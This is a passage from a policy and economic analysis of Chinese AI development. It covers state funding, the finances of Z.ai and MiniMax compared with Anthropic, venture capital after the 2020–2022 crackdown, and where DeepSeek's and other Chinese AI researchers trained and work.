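State money also puts off some fund managers, a drawback these comparisons leave out. For *Investing with the Government* (2024), Colonnelli, Li and Liu asked managers of Chinese private investment funds to rate profiles of possible investors. They varied the investors' characteristics at random and promised to introduce the managers to real investors like those they preferred. On average the managers disliked investors with government ties, mainly because they expected political interference, and managers of the best-performing private funds disliked them most. Guidance funds may therefore end up with weaker managers than their money could otherwise attract.

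Together, these studies suggest that Chinese subsidies buy capacity and market share at a high price, and that investors who choose individual companies do better than officials who pay for construction. None of the studies measures how state funding affects the quality of AI models.

### Whether hidden spending slows AI

Opacity could slow AI development in China if it let officials waste advanced chips, which are scarce, on bad projects. Most idle centres, however, have chips that frontier developers would not want, so better supervision would have saved a good deal of money but little useful computing power. Local governments might have helped more by giving developers vouchers instead of buying hardware, as the Economic Daily recommends. Developers could then have chosen their own chips, though they would still have been competing for the same limited supply.

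The waste is also small compared with the gap in private spending between China and the United States. The 2 trillion yuan programme would come to about $60 billion a year. Trivium China notes that the largest American cloud companies together expect to invest $760 billion in 2026. Even with no waste, the programme would amount to only 8 percent of that. Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion* (2026), citing Rhodium Group, puts investment by 13 leading Chinese companies at 932 billion yuan for 2026. These companies, which include the large internet groups, pay for much of China's AI, and private owners have good reason to avoid waste.

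China as a whole can afford its failed projects. The three rounds of the Big Fund total about half a percent of one year's GDP, spread over more than a decade. Local governments are in a weaker position. China's total debt has passed 300 percent of GDP, and new bank lending fell 17 percent in the first half of 2026, according to the *China Bulletin* (2026) of the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress. A county that has borrowed for an empty computing centre may have to cut other spending, and it will have less to invest in AI next time. A senior Chinese regulator has also warned that AI investment around the world was crowding out traditional industries by raising the cost of borrowing, according to AsiaOne's *AI investment is becoming overly concentrated, Chinese official says* (2026).

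Secrecy may even help Chinese chip companies avoid American restrictions. Washington has put SMIC, YMTC and many others on lists that restrict their access to American technology, and a fund that published all its investments would help American officials choose which companies to add next. Secrecy also makes Chinese progress hard to measure from outside, so a lack of visible results is weak evidence that the money achieved nothing. Published estimates of China's data centre capacity differ by a factor of 15, according to Everlyn and colleagues, even though buildings are far easier to count than investments.

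The more damaging problem is that Beijing itself may not know what local governments are doing. It can't correct mistakes it hasn't heard about, and local officials have reason to report how many racks and petaflops they have rather than how many paying customers. This probably made the glut of 2023 to 2025 larger and longer. State misallocation has therefore probably slowed frontier AI slightly, though much less than the chip shortage has. Over a longer period, the Big Fund's investments in SMIC and CXMT may have sped it up.

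### Public money in the United States

The United States discloses more about its spending. Recorded Future could list federal spending on AI and information technology research year by year, from $8.2 billion in 2021 to $10.4 billion in 2024. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion to support chip factories, and the Commerce Department publishes the recipient, amount and location of each award. The department also pays in stages, as companies reach agreed targets. This protected taxpayers when Wolfspeed, which makes chips for electric vehicles, went bankrupt in June 2025. The company had a preliminary agreement for up to $750 million but had received none of it.

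Disclosure has not prevented every poor choice. Intel won an award of up to $7.9 billion in November 2024, and three months later delayed its flagship Ohio factory until 2030 or later. In August 2025 the US government turned most of its remaining support for Intel into a stake of about 10 percent, which resembles a Big Fund investment. American states also compete for factories much as Chinese cities do. Wisconsin offered the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn about $3 billion in 2017 for a $10 billion display plant. Foxconn never built the plant as planned, and in 2021 agreed to invest $672 million in return for far smaller tax credits.

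State tax breaks for data centres are the closest American equivalent to China's hidden local subsidies. Many states do not disclose which companies benefit or by how much. Good Jobs First, a group that tracks subsidies, found in 2025 that at least ten states were each losing more than $100 million a year in revenue to these tax breaks. But American companies usually find tenants before they build, and Guo reports that only about 1 percent of North American data centre space is vacant. Private companies also pay for most of the chips and buildings. BOFIT (2026), a research institute at Finland's central bank, cites an estimate that American companies invested about ten times as much in data centres as Chinese ones in 2025.

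## Z.ai, MiniMax and the shortage of private money

Private companies pay for most AI development in both China and the United States, but China's start-ups have far less to spend than their American rivals. Z.ai and MiniMax listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange on 8 and 9 January 2026. Unlike Moonshot and DeepSeek, they must now publish their revenue, losses and cash holdings.

### Revenue, losses and computing costs

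Caixin (2025) reported that Z.ai's share sale valued the company at HK$51.8 billion ($6.7 billion) and was expected to raise around HK$5 billion. MiniMax raised a similar amount. The first-half 2026 figures below come from Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) and MiniMax's announcement of the same title, converted at 6.72 yuan to the dollar.

| First half of 2026 | Z.ai | MiniMax |
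|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $142 million | $117 million |
| Growth in a year | 400% | 283% |
| Gross margin | 26% | 18% |
| Research and development | $317 million | $297 million |
| Reported loss | $308 million | $358 million |
| Adjusted loss | $292 million | $293 million |
| Cash at the end of June | $594 million | $1,323 million |
| Bank loans | $331 million | $134 million |

MiniMax's cash figure includes short-term investments.

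In the first half of 2025, Z.ai earned 85 percent of its revenue by installing models on customers' own servers. A year later, 86.5 percent came from its open platform, where customers connect their software to Z.ai's models and pay by the token. This multiplied revenue but cut the gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the service, from 50 to 26 percent, because Z.ai now has to pay for the chips that answer each request. Li Di, founder of the AI company Nextie, told Beijing Business Today (2026) that earlier internet businesses could serve one more user at almost no cost, whereas every answer from an AI model uses chips and electricity.

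The companies' reported losses are a poor guide to how fast they spend money. Before listing, both had issued shares that investors could ask them to buy back. Accounting rules treat such shares as debt, which grows on paper when the company becomes more valuable. MiniMax's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025* (2026) reports a loss of $1.87 billion, most of it from this revaluation. Without such items, the loss was about $251 million. The shares became ordinary ones when the companies listed, so reported losses fell by 11 to 12 percent in the first half of 2026. But adjusted losses, which exclude the revaluation, rose by 12 percent at Z.ai and more than doubled at MiniMax.

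Epoch AI used the two companies' prospectuses to compare their 2025 spending with Anthropic's. The figures for Anthropic come from press reports and are less certain.

| | Anthropic, all of 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months | Z.ai, first half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4,500 million | $53 million | $27 million |
| Total expenses | $9,700 million | $314 million | $312 million |
| Compute for research and training | $4,100 million | $142 million | $183 million |
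| Compute for serving users | $2,700 million | $38 million | $9 million |
| Research compute per dollar of revenue | $0.91 | $2.68 | $6.78 |

At an annual rate, Z.ai and MiniMax together spent about $555 million on compute for research and training, roughly a seventh of what Anthropic spent. Relative to revenue, however, they spent much more than Anthropic. Compute was already their largest expense, so they could not have raised their research budgets much by cutting waste elsewhere and needed more customers or more investors.

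The difference has since grown. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Z.ai and MiniMax together spent about $814 million in the first half of the year on research, development and the direct costs of their services, including salaries. That is about $407 million a quarter, so Anthropic was spending more than 20 times as much.

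### How long the cash lasts

At the end of June, Z.ai had enough cash to last about a year at the rate of its adjusted loss, but it was probably spending faster than that. During the half-year it received roughly 4.4 billion yuan from its listing and 1.5 billion in new bank loans, yet its cash rose by only 1.7 billion. It therefore used about 4 billion yuan, twice its adjusted loss, although some of that may have gone into investments or a company it bought in the spring.

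This helps explain why Z.ai announced another share sale in June, five months after raising money in Hong Kong. It planned to raise up to 15 billion yuan ($2.2 billion) in Shanghai, more than three times what it had raised in Hong Kong, according to Lee's *Listed less than half a year, Knowledge Atlas seeks A-share return*. The full amount would cover almost four years of adjusted losses at the current rate.

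MiniMax is under less financial pressure. In July it raised about HK$15.9 billion ($2 billion) by selling new shares and bonds, which brought its cash to more than $3 billion. TMTPost's *MiniMax 的中报魔术* (2026) estimated that the cash would last three to five years and concluded that money was no longer the company's main constraint.

That estimate may be too generous. HK$6.5 billion of the July money came from bonds that are due in 2027. Holders can exchange them for shares at HK$335 each, but the shares were trading at HK$314 in late August. If the price stays below HK$335, MiniMax will probably have to repay the bonds in cash, which would take about a quarter of its reserves. Its losses are also growing. Citi expects an adjusted loss of $710 million for 2026. If that doubled every year, MiniMax would run out of money around mid-2028 even if it didn't have to repay the bonds.

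Anthropic lost money too, about $5.2 billion in 2025, or $1.16 for every dollar of revenue. In the first half of 2026, Z.ai lost $2.06 per dollar of revenue and MiniMax lost $2.51, both down sharply from a year earlier. American investors have been willing to cover much larger total losses, probably because the companies they fund already have much larger revenue.

### The revenue gap

OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning $105 billion a year by August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year, according to Epoch AI. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, said that month that his company's annual recurring revenue, or current sales scaled up to a year, had passed $800 million, according to Yicai Global's *MiniMax’s Shares Rise After Chinese AI Firm Narrows Loss* (2026). Z.ai's had passed $1 billion. The two Chinese companies were therefore together earning less than 2 percent as much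 as the two American ones.

MiniMax's figure may be too high. Its second-quarter revenue was about $75 million, or $300 million a year, so the figure implies that August sales ran at 2.7 times that pace. This is possible, because usage was rising steeply. But TMTPost relays a suspicion that MiniMax multiplies one week's revenue by 52, so a single good week could inflate the result. Other companies usually multiply one month's revenue by 12.

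A broader comparison is kinder to China. In *How do Chinese AI companies make money?* (2026), Wu and Ho of Epoch AI found that six leading Chinese AI firms earn about 10 percent of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue. They examined five sources of income:

- consumer apps
- access to models
- AI services for companies and governments
- licence fees
- indirect income through cloud computing and advertising

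Indirect income is the hardest to measure. If a company rents servers from Alibaba partly to run Alibaba's Qwen model, it is unclear how much of the bill counts as AI revenue. A better model may also help ByteDance sell more advertising without appearing in its accounts as a product.

The 10 percent figure probably understates the difference between the two countries. It compares six Chinese firms with two American ones, leaving out Google, Microsoft and Meta, which also earn money from AI through cloud services and advertising.

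### Why customers pay so little

*Where China's AI models really make money*, a commentary by the Chinese research firm LeadLeo published by Bamboo Works, offers several explanations. Chinese consumers got used to free apps during the mobile internet era, and the most popular chatbots are still free. Chinese companies usually approve software budgets project by project, which suits custom installations better than subscriptions. They also tend to apply AI to customer service and marketing copy, short tasks that use few tokens, whereas Western companies use it more for programming and professional analysis.

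MiniMax's accounts partly support the idea that Chinese users are reluctant to pay. More than 212 million people have used its consumer apps, and fewer than 1 percent have paid. The company earned 61 percent of its revenue outside mainland China in the first half of 2026. But its mainland revenue grew more than fivefold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold elsewhere. Chinese customers are therefore starting to pay, at least for models that do useful work.

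Price wars have also held revenue down. In May 2024, after DeepSeek released a very cheap model, Alibaba cut the price of one of its models by 97 percent and Baidu made two of its models free. Large internet companies can afford this because they earn their money from other businesses, but a start-up that sells only models has to match their prices or lose customers.

Even so, a company with a good enough model can charge more. Z.ai doubled its average price in the first eight months of 2026, while use of its platform grew more than 40-fold. MiniMax launched its M3 model on 1 June 2026 at twice the price of the previous one. Its shares fell almost 16 percent that day, and about a week later it permanently halved the price. M3 scored 45 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, well behind Kimi K3's 57. Z.ai and MiniMax sell to much the same customers, so the difference probably came from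 the quality of their models. This suggests that weak models cause low revenue as well as result from it, so a company can get stuck with both.

Open weights can also reduce what developers earn. A company that downloads GLM or Kimi can run it on its own servers and pay the developer nothing. It can also use the model through a cloud platform such as Alibaba's Model Studio, which sells access to models from Z.ai, MiniMax and DeepSeek alongside Qwen. LeadLeo argues that cloud companies keep most of the money from such sales because customers are really paying for computing power.

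This hurts start-ups more than it hurts China. Alibaba also develops frontier models, and it can spend what it earns from hosting GLM on the next version of Qwen. Free weights also attract customers who might never have tried an unfamiliar Chinese company. MiniMax says developers downloaded its H3 video model more than 24 million times in three weeks, although it is too early to tell how many will pay.

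### Private investment and capital spending

Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025, 23 times the $12.4 billion they put into Chinese ones, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report* for 2026. OpenAI's $40 billion funding round alone was more than three times the Chinese total.

These totals mostly cover outside investment in unlisted companies, so they omit much of the money that funds Chinese AI. DeepSeek grew with money from its parent hedge fund. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent pay for their models out of their own income, as Google and Meta do. Even Meituan, best known for delivering food, has trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters and says it used only Chinese chips, according to Fortune (2026). The totals also exclude share sales on stock exchanges, and MiniMax's July fundraising alone equals about a sixth of China's total for 2025.

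The figures also leave out state money, except where it went into the same funding rounds. Adding to China's total all of the $16 billion a year that Recorded Future estimated for guidance funds would still leave the United States ahead by about ten to one.

The gap is smaller among large companies. The biggest American cloud companies expect to invest about $760 billion in 2026, against about $139 billion for 13 leading Chinese companies, a ratio of 5.5 to one. These totals cover somewhat different kinds of spending, and Chinese companies often get less for their money because they buy weaker chips or pay inflated prices for smuggled ones. But the gap is still much smaller than the 23 to one ratio, which suggests that the shortage of private money is mostly a problem for start-ups.

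For the large companies, chips are probably scarcer than money. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than $35 billion worth of Nvidia workstation cards, most of which they may never receive. MiniMax may now be in a similar position. At November's price, $1 billion would rent almost 16,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips for a year. MiniMax can afford that, but under the remote access rule, a data centre abroad would need a licence to sell it that much computing power.

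If Washington dropped its export controls, a lack of money would soon limit the start-ups instead. Anthropic spends about three times as much on compute in one quarter as MiniMax holds in cash. Because a lack of chips already slows the start-ups, a lack of money now adds much less delay than it would on its own.

A shortage of money did hurt the start-ups before they had access to the stock market. By the end of 2025 several of the "AI Tigers", a group of well-funded start-ups that included Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot, had stopped developing foundation models as costs rose, according to Caixin (2025). This left China with fewer teams that might make an original advance, though the loss was smaller if their researchers and chips went to companies that were still developing models. Some American start-ups also stopped for similar reasons.

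### The crackdown of 2020 to 2022

Many investors date the decline of Chinese venture capital to 3 November 2020, when the Shanghai stock exchange suspended Ant Group's share sale two days before it was due to be completed. Ant, the financial company affiliated with Alibaba, had expected to raise at least $34 billion in what would have been the largest share sale in history. Its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised China's financial regulators in a speech the previous month.

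The government soon acted against other companies. In April 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its dominant position. That July the Cyberspace Administration of China began a security review of the ride-hailing company Didi, days after it listed in New York, and the government banned companies from tutoring children in school subjects for profit.

This could reduce investment in start-ups in two ways. Venture capitalists lose money on most companies and depend on selling their stakes in a few very successful ones, either through a listing or to a buyer. They had less reason to back any start-up once a listing could collapse at the last moment. Alibaba and Tencent had also been among the largest investors in start-ups, and both became more cautious. The timing was bad for AI, because Chinese venture capital was already shrinking when OpenAI released ChatGPT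 in November 2022.

The crackdown coincided with strict Covid lockdowns and a property slump in China, and with rising American interest rates, which made risky investments less attractive everywhere. According to the research company Zero2IPO, venture capital and private equity investment in China fell from about 1.42 trillion yuan in 2021 to 693 billion in 2023. Venture investment also fell by about half over those two years in the United States, which had no such crackdown, according to PitchBook and the National Venture Capital Association. It is therefore hard to tell from the fall in the Chinese total how much damage the crackdown did.

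*Antitrust Platform Regulation and Entrepreneurship* (Rong, Sokol, Zhou and Zhu, 2024) comes closer to isolating its effect. The paper compares venture investment in the industries most affected by China's November 2020 draft antitrust guidelines for internet platforms with investment in other industries, before and after the draft. Investment in the affected industries fell relative to the others. This comparison removes the influence of lockdowns and interest rates as long as they affected both groups equally.

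But that effect is on internet platforms, and investors may have moved some of the money into other industries. Beijing wanted them to put less into shopping and delivery apps and more into chips, machinery and other advanced technology. AI start-ups could have gained from this shift even as the crackdown made investors more nervous in general. No study has separated the two effects for AI, so any estimate of how much the crackdown contributed to the current gap is a guess.

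### Foreign investors and repayment clauses

American investors once supplied much of the money for China's best-known start-ups. Many had become wary before the US government restricted their investments, and in 2023 the American firm Sequoia Capital announced that it would separate from its Chinese business. A US Treasury rule that took effect on 2 January 2025 bans Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop AI for military use or mass surveillance, or that use more than 10²⁵ operations to train any model. Investors have to notify the Treasury if a company uses more than 10²³ operations to train a model.

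Moonshot probably used a little over half of the higher limit to train Kimi K2.5, so a training run twice as large would cross it. The rule therefore affects companies just as they approach the frontier and need the most money. It exempts publicly traded shares, which gives companies such as Moonshot another reason to list.

With fewer foreign investors, start-ups depend more on Chinese funds, whose terms are often harsher. Lifeng Partners, a Shanghai law firm, estimated in 2024 that more than 80 percent of venture capital and private equity deals in China gave investors the right to demand their money back. A company typically has to buy back the investors' shares, with interest, if it fails to go public or reach a revenue target by a certain date. Many contracts also make the founder personally liable. A founder who cannot pay may be put on a national list of debtors, which restricts air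 travel and makes it hard to start another company.

State funds have a particular reason to insist on these clauses, because officials can get into trouble for losing public money. In January 2025 the State Council told guidance funds to accept some losses and not to judge managers on individual investments.

Personal debt would discourage founders from trying ideas that will probably fail but could be very valuable. Rui Ma, co-founder of the research company Tech Buzz China, told ForkLog that Chinese start-ups tend to pursue quick profits, for example from government contracts, and find it harder to raise the capital needed to win customers worldwide. In the ranking she was discussing, which left out Alibaba and Tencent, the highest-earning Chinese AI company made an app that identifies plants.

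Still, the clauses did not stop founders from starting Moonshot, Z.ai or MiniMax. The clauses probably have the greatest effect on people who never start a company, and there is no good count of those people.

Listing greatly improved Z.ai's balance sheet. At the end of 2025 its liabilities exceeded its assets by 8.1 billion yuan, largely because its investors could still demand repayment. They lost that right when the company listed, and by June its assets exceeded its liabilities by 4.4 billion yuan.

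### The recovery since 2025

The political mood improved in February 2025, when Xi Jinping met leading entrepreneurs, including Jack Ma, a few weeks after DeepSeek released R1. By April 2026, share listings in Hong Kong had reached a five-year high, helped by AI companies and the chip designer Biren, according to Fortune (2026). MiniMax also began preparing to list on the mainland (China Daily, *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch*, 2026).

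High share prices have made it far cheaper for these companies to raise money. On 1 September 2026 Z.ai's shares stood at HK$1,230, more than ten times their January offer price, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss* (2026). At that price, selling new shares worth 1 percent of the company would have raised about HK$5.5 billion, more than Z.ai expected from its entire listing.

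Share prices can also fall quickly. Z.ai's shares lost 40 percent in two days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July. MiniMax's shares fell about 85 percent between their March high and their July low, and the company had to sell new shares at a discount. A start-up that needs cash just after a rival releases a better model could therefore struggle to pay for its own next model.

Private investment in unlisted companies has recovered more slowly. Stanford's figure for China rose by a third in 2025, from $9.3 billion to $12.4 billion. American investment more than doubled, going from about 12 times China's to 23 times.

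### Whether weak demand prevents China from leading

Some economists think China's shortage of AI revenue reflects a deeper problem with its political system. Guo and Xu (2026), in *Why China can’t win the AI-led industrial revolution*, argue that the Communist Party's control over banks, courts and companies can produce isolated successes such as DeepSeek, but not the long series of inventions that an industrial revolution requires. They compare DeepSeek to the Soviet Union's 1957 satellite, Sputnik, which did not stop the country from falling behind.

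Their central claim is that weak demand slows AI development in China. The state controls so many resources that households have little to spend, while state-directed investment builds more factories than the country needs. Prices fall, companies earn less and unemployment rises, so firms have little reason to pay for automation. AI developers then lack the revenue to improve their products and the data they would get from more users. In the United States, by contrast, high wages make labour-saving technology valuable.

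The revenue figures fit this account well. The figures for computing power, 75 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China, also roughly match Epoch AI's newer estimates of 72 and about 10 percent, which cover only chips added since 2022.

Other evidence is harder to reconcile with weak demand for AI and automation. China processed about 140 trillion tokens a day by the spring of 2026, according to Fortune, compared with 100 billion at the start of 2024. People and companies clearly want to use AI, even if they pay little for it. China also installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Overcapacity can even increase demand for automation, since companies that compete fiercely on price need to cut their costs.

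Guo and Xu's weakest argument is that no industrial revolution has begun outside "advanced democratic capitalism". Britain industrialised when only a small minority of its people could vote, and the German Empire led the world in chemicals under a government that answered to the emperor. There have also been too few industrial revolutions to establish a rule.

The first objection to their argument is often that the performance gap is small. Chinese models trailed U.S. models by seven months on average and by about three in December 2026, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) counts several organisations in both countries near the frontier. This is strong evidence that Chinese companies have followed closely despite weak demand, but weaker evidence that they could lead, because followers can copy methods that others paid to discover.

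Low costs help Chinese companies follow the leading developers on less revenue. Z.ai cut its cost per token by 80 percent between January and August 2026, partly by running models on more than 100,000 Chinese chips. Its 981 employees cost an average of about $146,000 a year, including shares, which is very little for a frontier developer. But staff made up less than a quarter of its expenses in 2025. Chinese developers have no similar price advantage on advanced chips, which a company must buy or rent to train a much larger model than anyone else's.

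Weak demand at home therefore probably does more to keep Chinese start-ups from taking the lead than to put them further behind. They can partly make up for it by selling abroad, which Fortune (2026) describes as a common response to China's smaller profits and tighter capital. Foreign governments may limit these sales. The United States put Z.ai on a trade blacklist in 2025, and several American states have banned DeepSeek from official networks, as *Chinese AI models are popular. But can they make money?* notes. Similar restrictions in other countries would especially hurt MiniMax, which earns most of its revenue outside mainland China.

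## DeepSeek's researchers and the training of AI talent in China

Developers need people who know how to train large models, as well as money and chips. China now has more active AI researchers than the United States, Britain and Europe combined, according to The Economist's *China’s lead in the battle for AI talent*. Observers once expected a shortage. MIT Technology Review's *China’s path to AI domination has a problem* described a brain drain, in which Chinese universities taught many future AI researchers who then left for the United States. But more than half of the DeepSeek researchers whose careers are on record have never worked or studied abroad. If China still has a weakness in AI talent, it is probably in the experience its researchers have had the chance to gain rather than in their number.

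### The authors of DeepSeek's papers

DeepSeek names hundreds of people as authors of its papers, which makes its staff unusually easy to study. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) looked up the 223 people named on DeepSeek's first five papers, using OpenAlex, a research catalogue that records the institution each author gives on each publication. They reconstructed each person's career by putting these institutions in date order. They found profiles for 211 authors and at least one institution for 201.

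In June 2026 the Hoover Institution, the Stanford research centre where Zegart works, published an update that added two newer papers.

| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with a known institution | 201 | 271 |
| Chinese institutions only | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Any American institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |

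In the first study, 31 of the 49 people with an American affiliation had it for only one year. Nine had one for five years or more, and only three of those were still at American institutions. In the update, 70 percent of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China, which the Hoover Institution treats as an American failure to keep the people that American universities train. But the sample can't show how often Chinese researchers go home, because everyone in it had helped to build models for a company in China. A sample of Google's researchers couldn't show this either, since it would presumably include many Chinese people who stayed in the United States.

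The career histories also contain errors. The American institutions in the first study include Pfizer, Boston Children's Hospital and a cancer centre in Texas, which are unlikely former employers for developers of language models. OpenAlex probably confused some authors with other people of the same name. It lists DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as moving repeatedly between China and the United States, although he studied in Hangzhou and built his hedge fund there.

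Mix-ups like these attribute foreign careers to people who never left China, so the share of home-grown researchers is probably higher than the table suggests. The update also lacks institutions for 85 of the 356 authors. In the first study, authors without this information had published very little and were probably junior. If all 85 had spent their whole careers in China, the home-grown share would rise from 54 to 65 percent. OpenAlex can also overstate the home-grown share, because it misses people who took a degree abroad but published nothing there.

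The backgrounds of the most important researchers are especially unclear. The Hoover Institution found that only ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers had exclusively Chinese affiliations, while The Economist found that none of R1's core contributors had a foreign degree. Both findings could be correct, because the two groups only partly overlap and a research visit can give someone a foreign affiliation without a foreign degree. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* describes DeepSeek's whole team as educated entirely in China, but the records can't support that claim.

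Zegart and Johnston disputed press reports that portrayed the team as young and untested. They pointed out that the 31 people who worked on all five early papers had a median of 501 citations, compared with 338 for the 265 people listed on an OpenAI report on o1. However, this compares DeepSeek's core team with OpenAI's full list. DeepSeek's full list had a median of 249 citations and an average of 1,059, while OpenAI's average was 4,403. A few very prominent researchers raised OpenAI's average, and DeepSeek seems to have had fewer such researchers. DeepSeek's list also includes data labellers and compliance staff, who probably lowered its figures.

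### Where leading researchers study and work

MacroPolo, an American think tank that has since closed, made the best-known count of leading AI researchers. It used papers from NeurIPS, probably the most prestigious AI conference. According to MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, its staff randomly sampled 175 accepted papers from 2019 and 186 from 2022, then looked up every author's education and employer. They treated the country of an author's first degree as the country of origin. The Economist applied the same method to 600 papers from December 2025, which had almost 4,000 authors.

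The table combines The Economist's results with earlier ones from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) and from OODA Loop, which gives the American share of first degrees in 2022.

| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | Nearly half | 50% |
| First degree from the United States | 20% | 18% | 12% |
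| At Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| At American institutions | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Those with a Chinese first degree who are in China | About a third | 58% | 68% |

China has gained mostly by keeping its own graduates. People with a first degree from China account for about 34 of the 37 percentage points in its 2025 share. The percentage of Chinese authors with graduate degrees from abroad who had returned also rose, from 12 percent in 2019 to 28 percent in 2025.

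The American share fell by almost half, but the conference grew so much that American institutions still had more authors than before. NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and 5,290 in 2025, according to MacroPolo and KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. The average number of authors per paper also rose, from about 3.9 in the 2019 sample to about 6.6 in the 2025 sample. The total number of authors, counting a person once for each paper, therefore rose more than sixfold. The number at American institutions more than tripled, while the number at Chinese institutions rose about 21-fold.

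The Economist projects that leading researchers in China could outnumber those in the United States by two to one in 2028. That would require another shift as large as the one since 2022, but that shift was little more than half as large as the one in the three years before 2022.

Larger datasets also show China's strength in AI talent. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) analysed every paper that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. KrASIA reports that Tsinghua University had the most authors in this data, followed by Google and two other Chinese universities. Tech Buzz China's *China AI Atlas* tracks 10,969 researchers through their profiles on OpenReview, a website that handles submissions to AI conferences. It finds that 79 percent of those with Chinese doctorates are now in China.

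### What conference papers leave out

A person can be very good at training frontier models and never publish at NeurIPS. The leading American companies keep much of their best work secret, while Chinese companies publish many of their methods. Chinese academics also often need papers at top conferences to win promotion. Both factors make China's share of NeurIPS authors larger than its share of the people who know most about building frontier models.

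The Economist found that 15 percent of 483 GPT-5 contributors had at least one degree from a Chinese institution, whereas about 35 percent of NeurIPS authors at American institutions had a Chinese first degree. The comparison isn't exact, because the GPT-5 list includes marketing and design staff. The share also varies widely between companies. When Meta set up its "superintelligence" laboratory in 2025, a leaked staff list described half of the researchers as being from China.

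NeurIPS authors are also a much broader group than "top AI researchers" suggests. The conference accepts about a quarter of submissions, and many authors are students. Students make up 47 percent of China's active AI researchers, compared with about 30 percent in the West. The share of Chinese-born researchers can be very different in counts of more selective papers. MacroPolo (2019) found that they did about 25 percent of the upper-tier work at the 2018 conference but only 9 percent of the most elite work. The elite group had 113 authors, and the 9 percent figure is too old to describe China in 2026.

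China's five-point lead over the United States in 2025 could be due to sampling error, but its rise from 11 to 37 percent is too large to be explained that way. Authors of the same paper often work together, so it is safer to treat each paper as a single observation. With 600 papers, the margin of error on the gap between the two countries is about 6.6 percentage points.

### Chinese researchers in the United States

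Sheehan, who had worked on MacroPolo's first count, and Zhuang traced the 100 Chinese researchers in the 2019 sample who were at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still in the United States, ten had moved to China and three had gone elsewhere. The sample was chosen before anyone knew who would return, so it avoids the problem with the DeepSeek study.

Some of the 87 may still leave. Tech Buzz China finds that researchers who return to China typically do so seven to ten years after finishing their doctorates, and some of the sample were still students in 2019.

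A few returning researchers can also have a large effect. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot in 2023. Without him, China might not have had the Kimi models. Two of the others took leading positions at large technology companies, and five became professors at top Chinese universities.

Most Chinese researchers already in the United States therefore stay, but more younger Chinese researchers never come. American visa delays, American suspicion of Chinese scientists, and better jobs in China have probably contributed.

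### What Chinese companies look for

*What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) found that DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba asked for a minimum of 1.6 years of experience on average for technical jobs, compared with 5.5 years at leading American companies. The Chinese average counts jobs for new graduates as requiring no experience. Among postings that gave a number, it was 3.4 years.

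This is consistent with a shortage of senior staff, but there are other explanations. The Chinese government presses universities to find jobs for their graduates through campus recruitment, and campus postings account for almost 20 percent of the engineering jobs in the sample. ByteDance has a programme specifically for students and recent graduates. Liang says that DeepSeek hires for ability rather than experience. Recruiting this way might break employment law in the United States, so American companies may look more demanding than they are.

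Because of the chip shortage, Chinese companies have a much greater need than American developers for engineers who can get good results from several incompatible brands of chip. ByteDance advertised for an engineer to make its models run faster on Nvidia chips, using Nvidia's CUDA software. For another job, it preferred people who had worked with Ascend or Cambricon chips. Engineers who adapt software to a new chip have less time to improve the model.

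Start-ups also advertised for staff to obtain or run computing capacity. Moonshot sought people to rent cloud capacity and procure data centres, and DeepSeek sought someone to help run a data centre in Inner Mongolia. These advertisements are weaker evidence of a worker shortage, since companies often advertise jobs they can fill easily, and one advertisement may lead to many hires.

Chinese AI jobs are also more spread out than American ones. Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai together appear in 93 percent of the Chinese postings that give a location, while San Francisco alone has about 85 percent of the jobs at leading American developers. An engineer in San Francisco can join a competitor without moving house, which probably helps ideas spread. Chinese companies can partly make up for this by publishing their methods. MiniMax had 16 openings in San Francisco, where it can recruit people with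 American experience who don't want to move to China.

### Universities and pay

China's universities have expanded AI teaching very quickly. In Packer and Huang (2025), *Can China’s universities power it to victory in the global AI race?*, Futao Huang of Hiroshima University warned that many top universities had admitted more students without a matching increase in teachers, research money or laboratories. Ruibin Bai of the University of Nottingham Ningbo China described "a dramatic expansion in the staff recruitment" in the same article. Both could be right if student numbers grew faster than staff numbers, but neither gave figures showing whether they did.

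Promotion rules could harm students' training more than large classes do. An academic who needs several conference papers for promotion has a reason to choose small projects with predictable results. Preparing training data or keeping thousands of chips running may teach a student more about frontier models but produce fewer papers. American academics are also under pressure to publish, and nobody has measured whether the difference slows Chinese companies. DeepSeek has hired heavily from Chinese universities and still built R1, so the harm to the best graduates can't be severe.

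Pay is lower in China, though the difference is hard to measure for people with the same skills. Z.ai's average cost of about $146,000 per employee covers all its staff, not just its researchers. The Qiming Plan, a Chinese programme for attracting scientists from abroad, offers salaries above 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), along with research grants and help with housing. The best researchers can earn far more in the United States. But lower salaries allow Chinese companies to employ more people for the same money.

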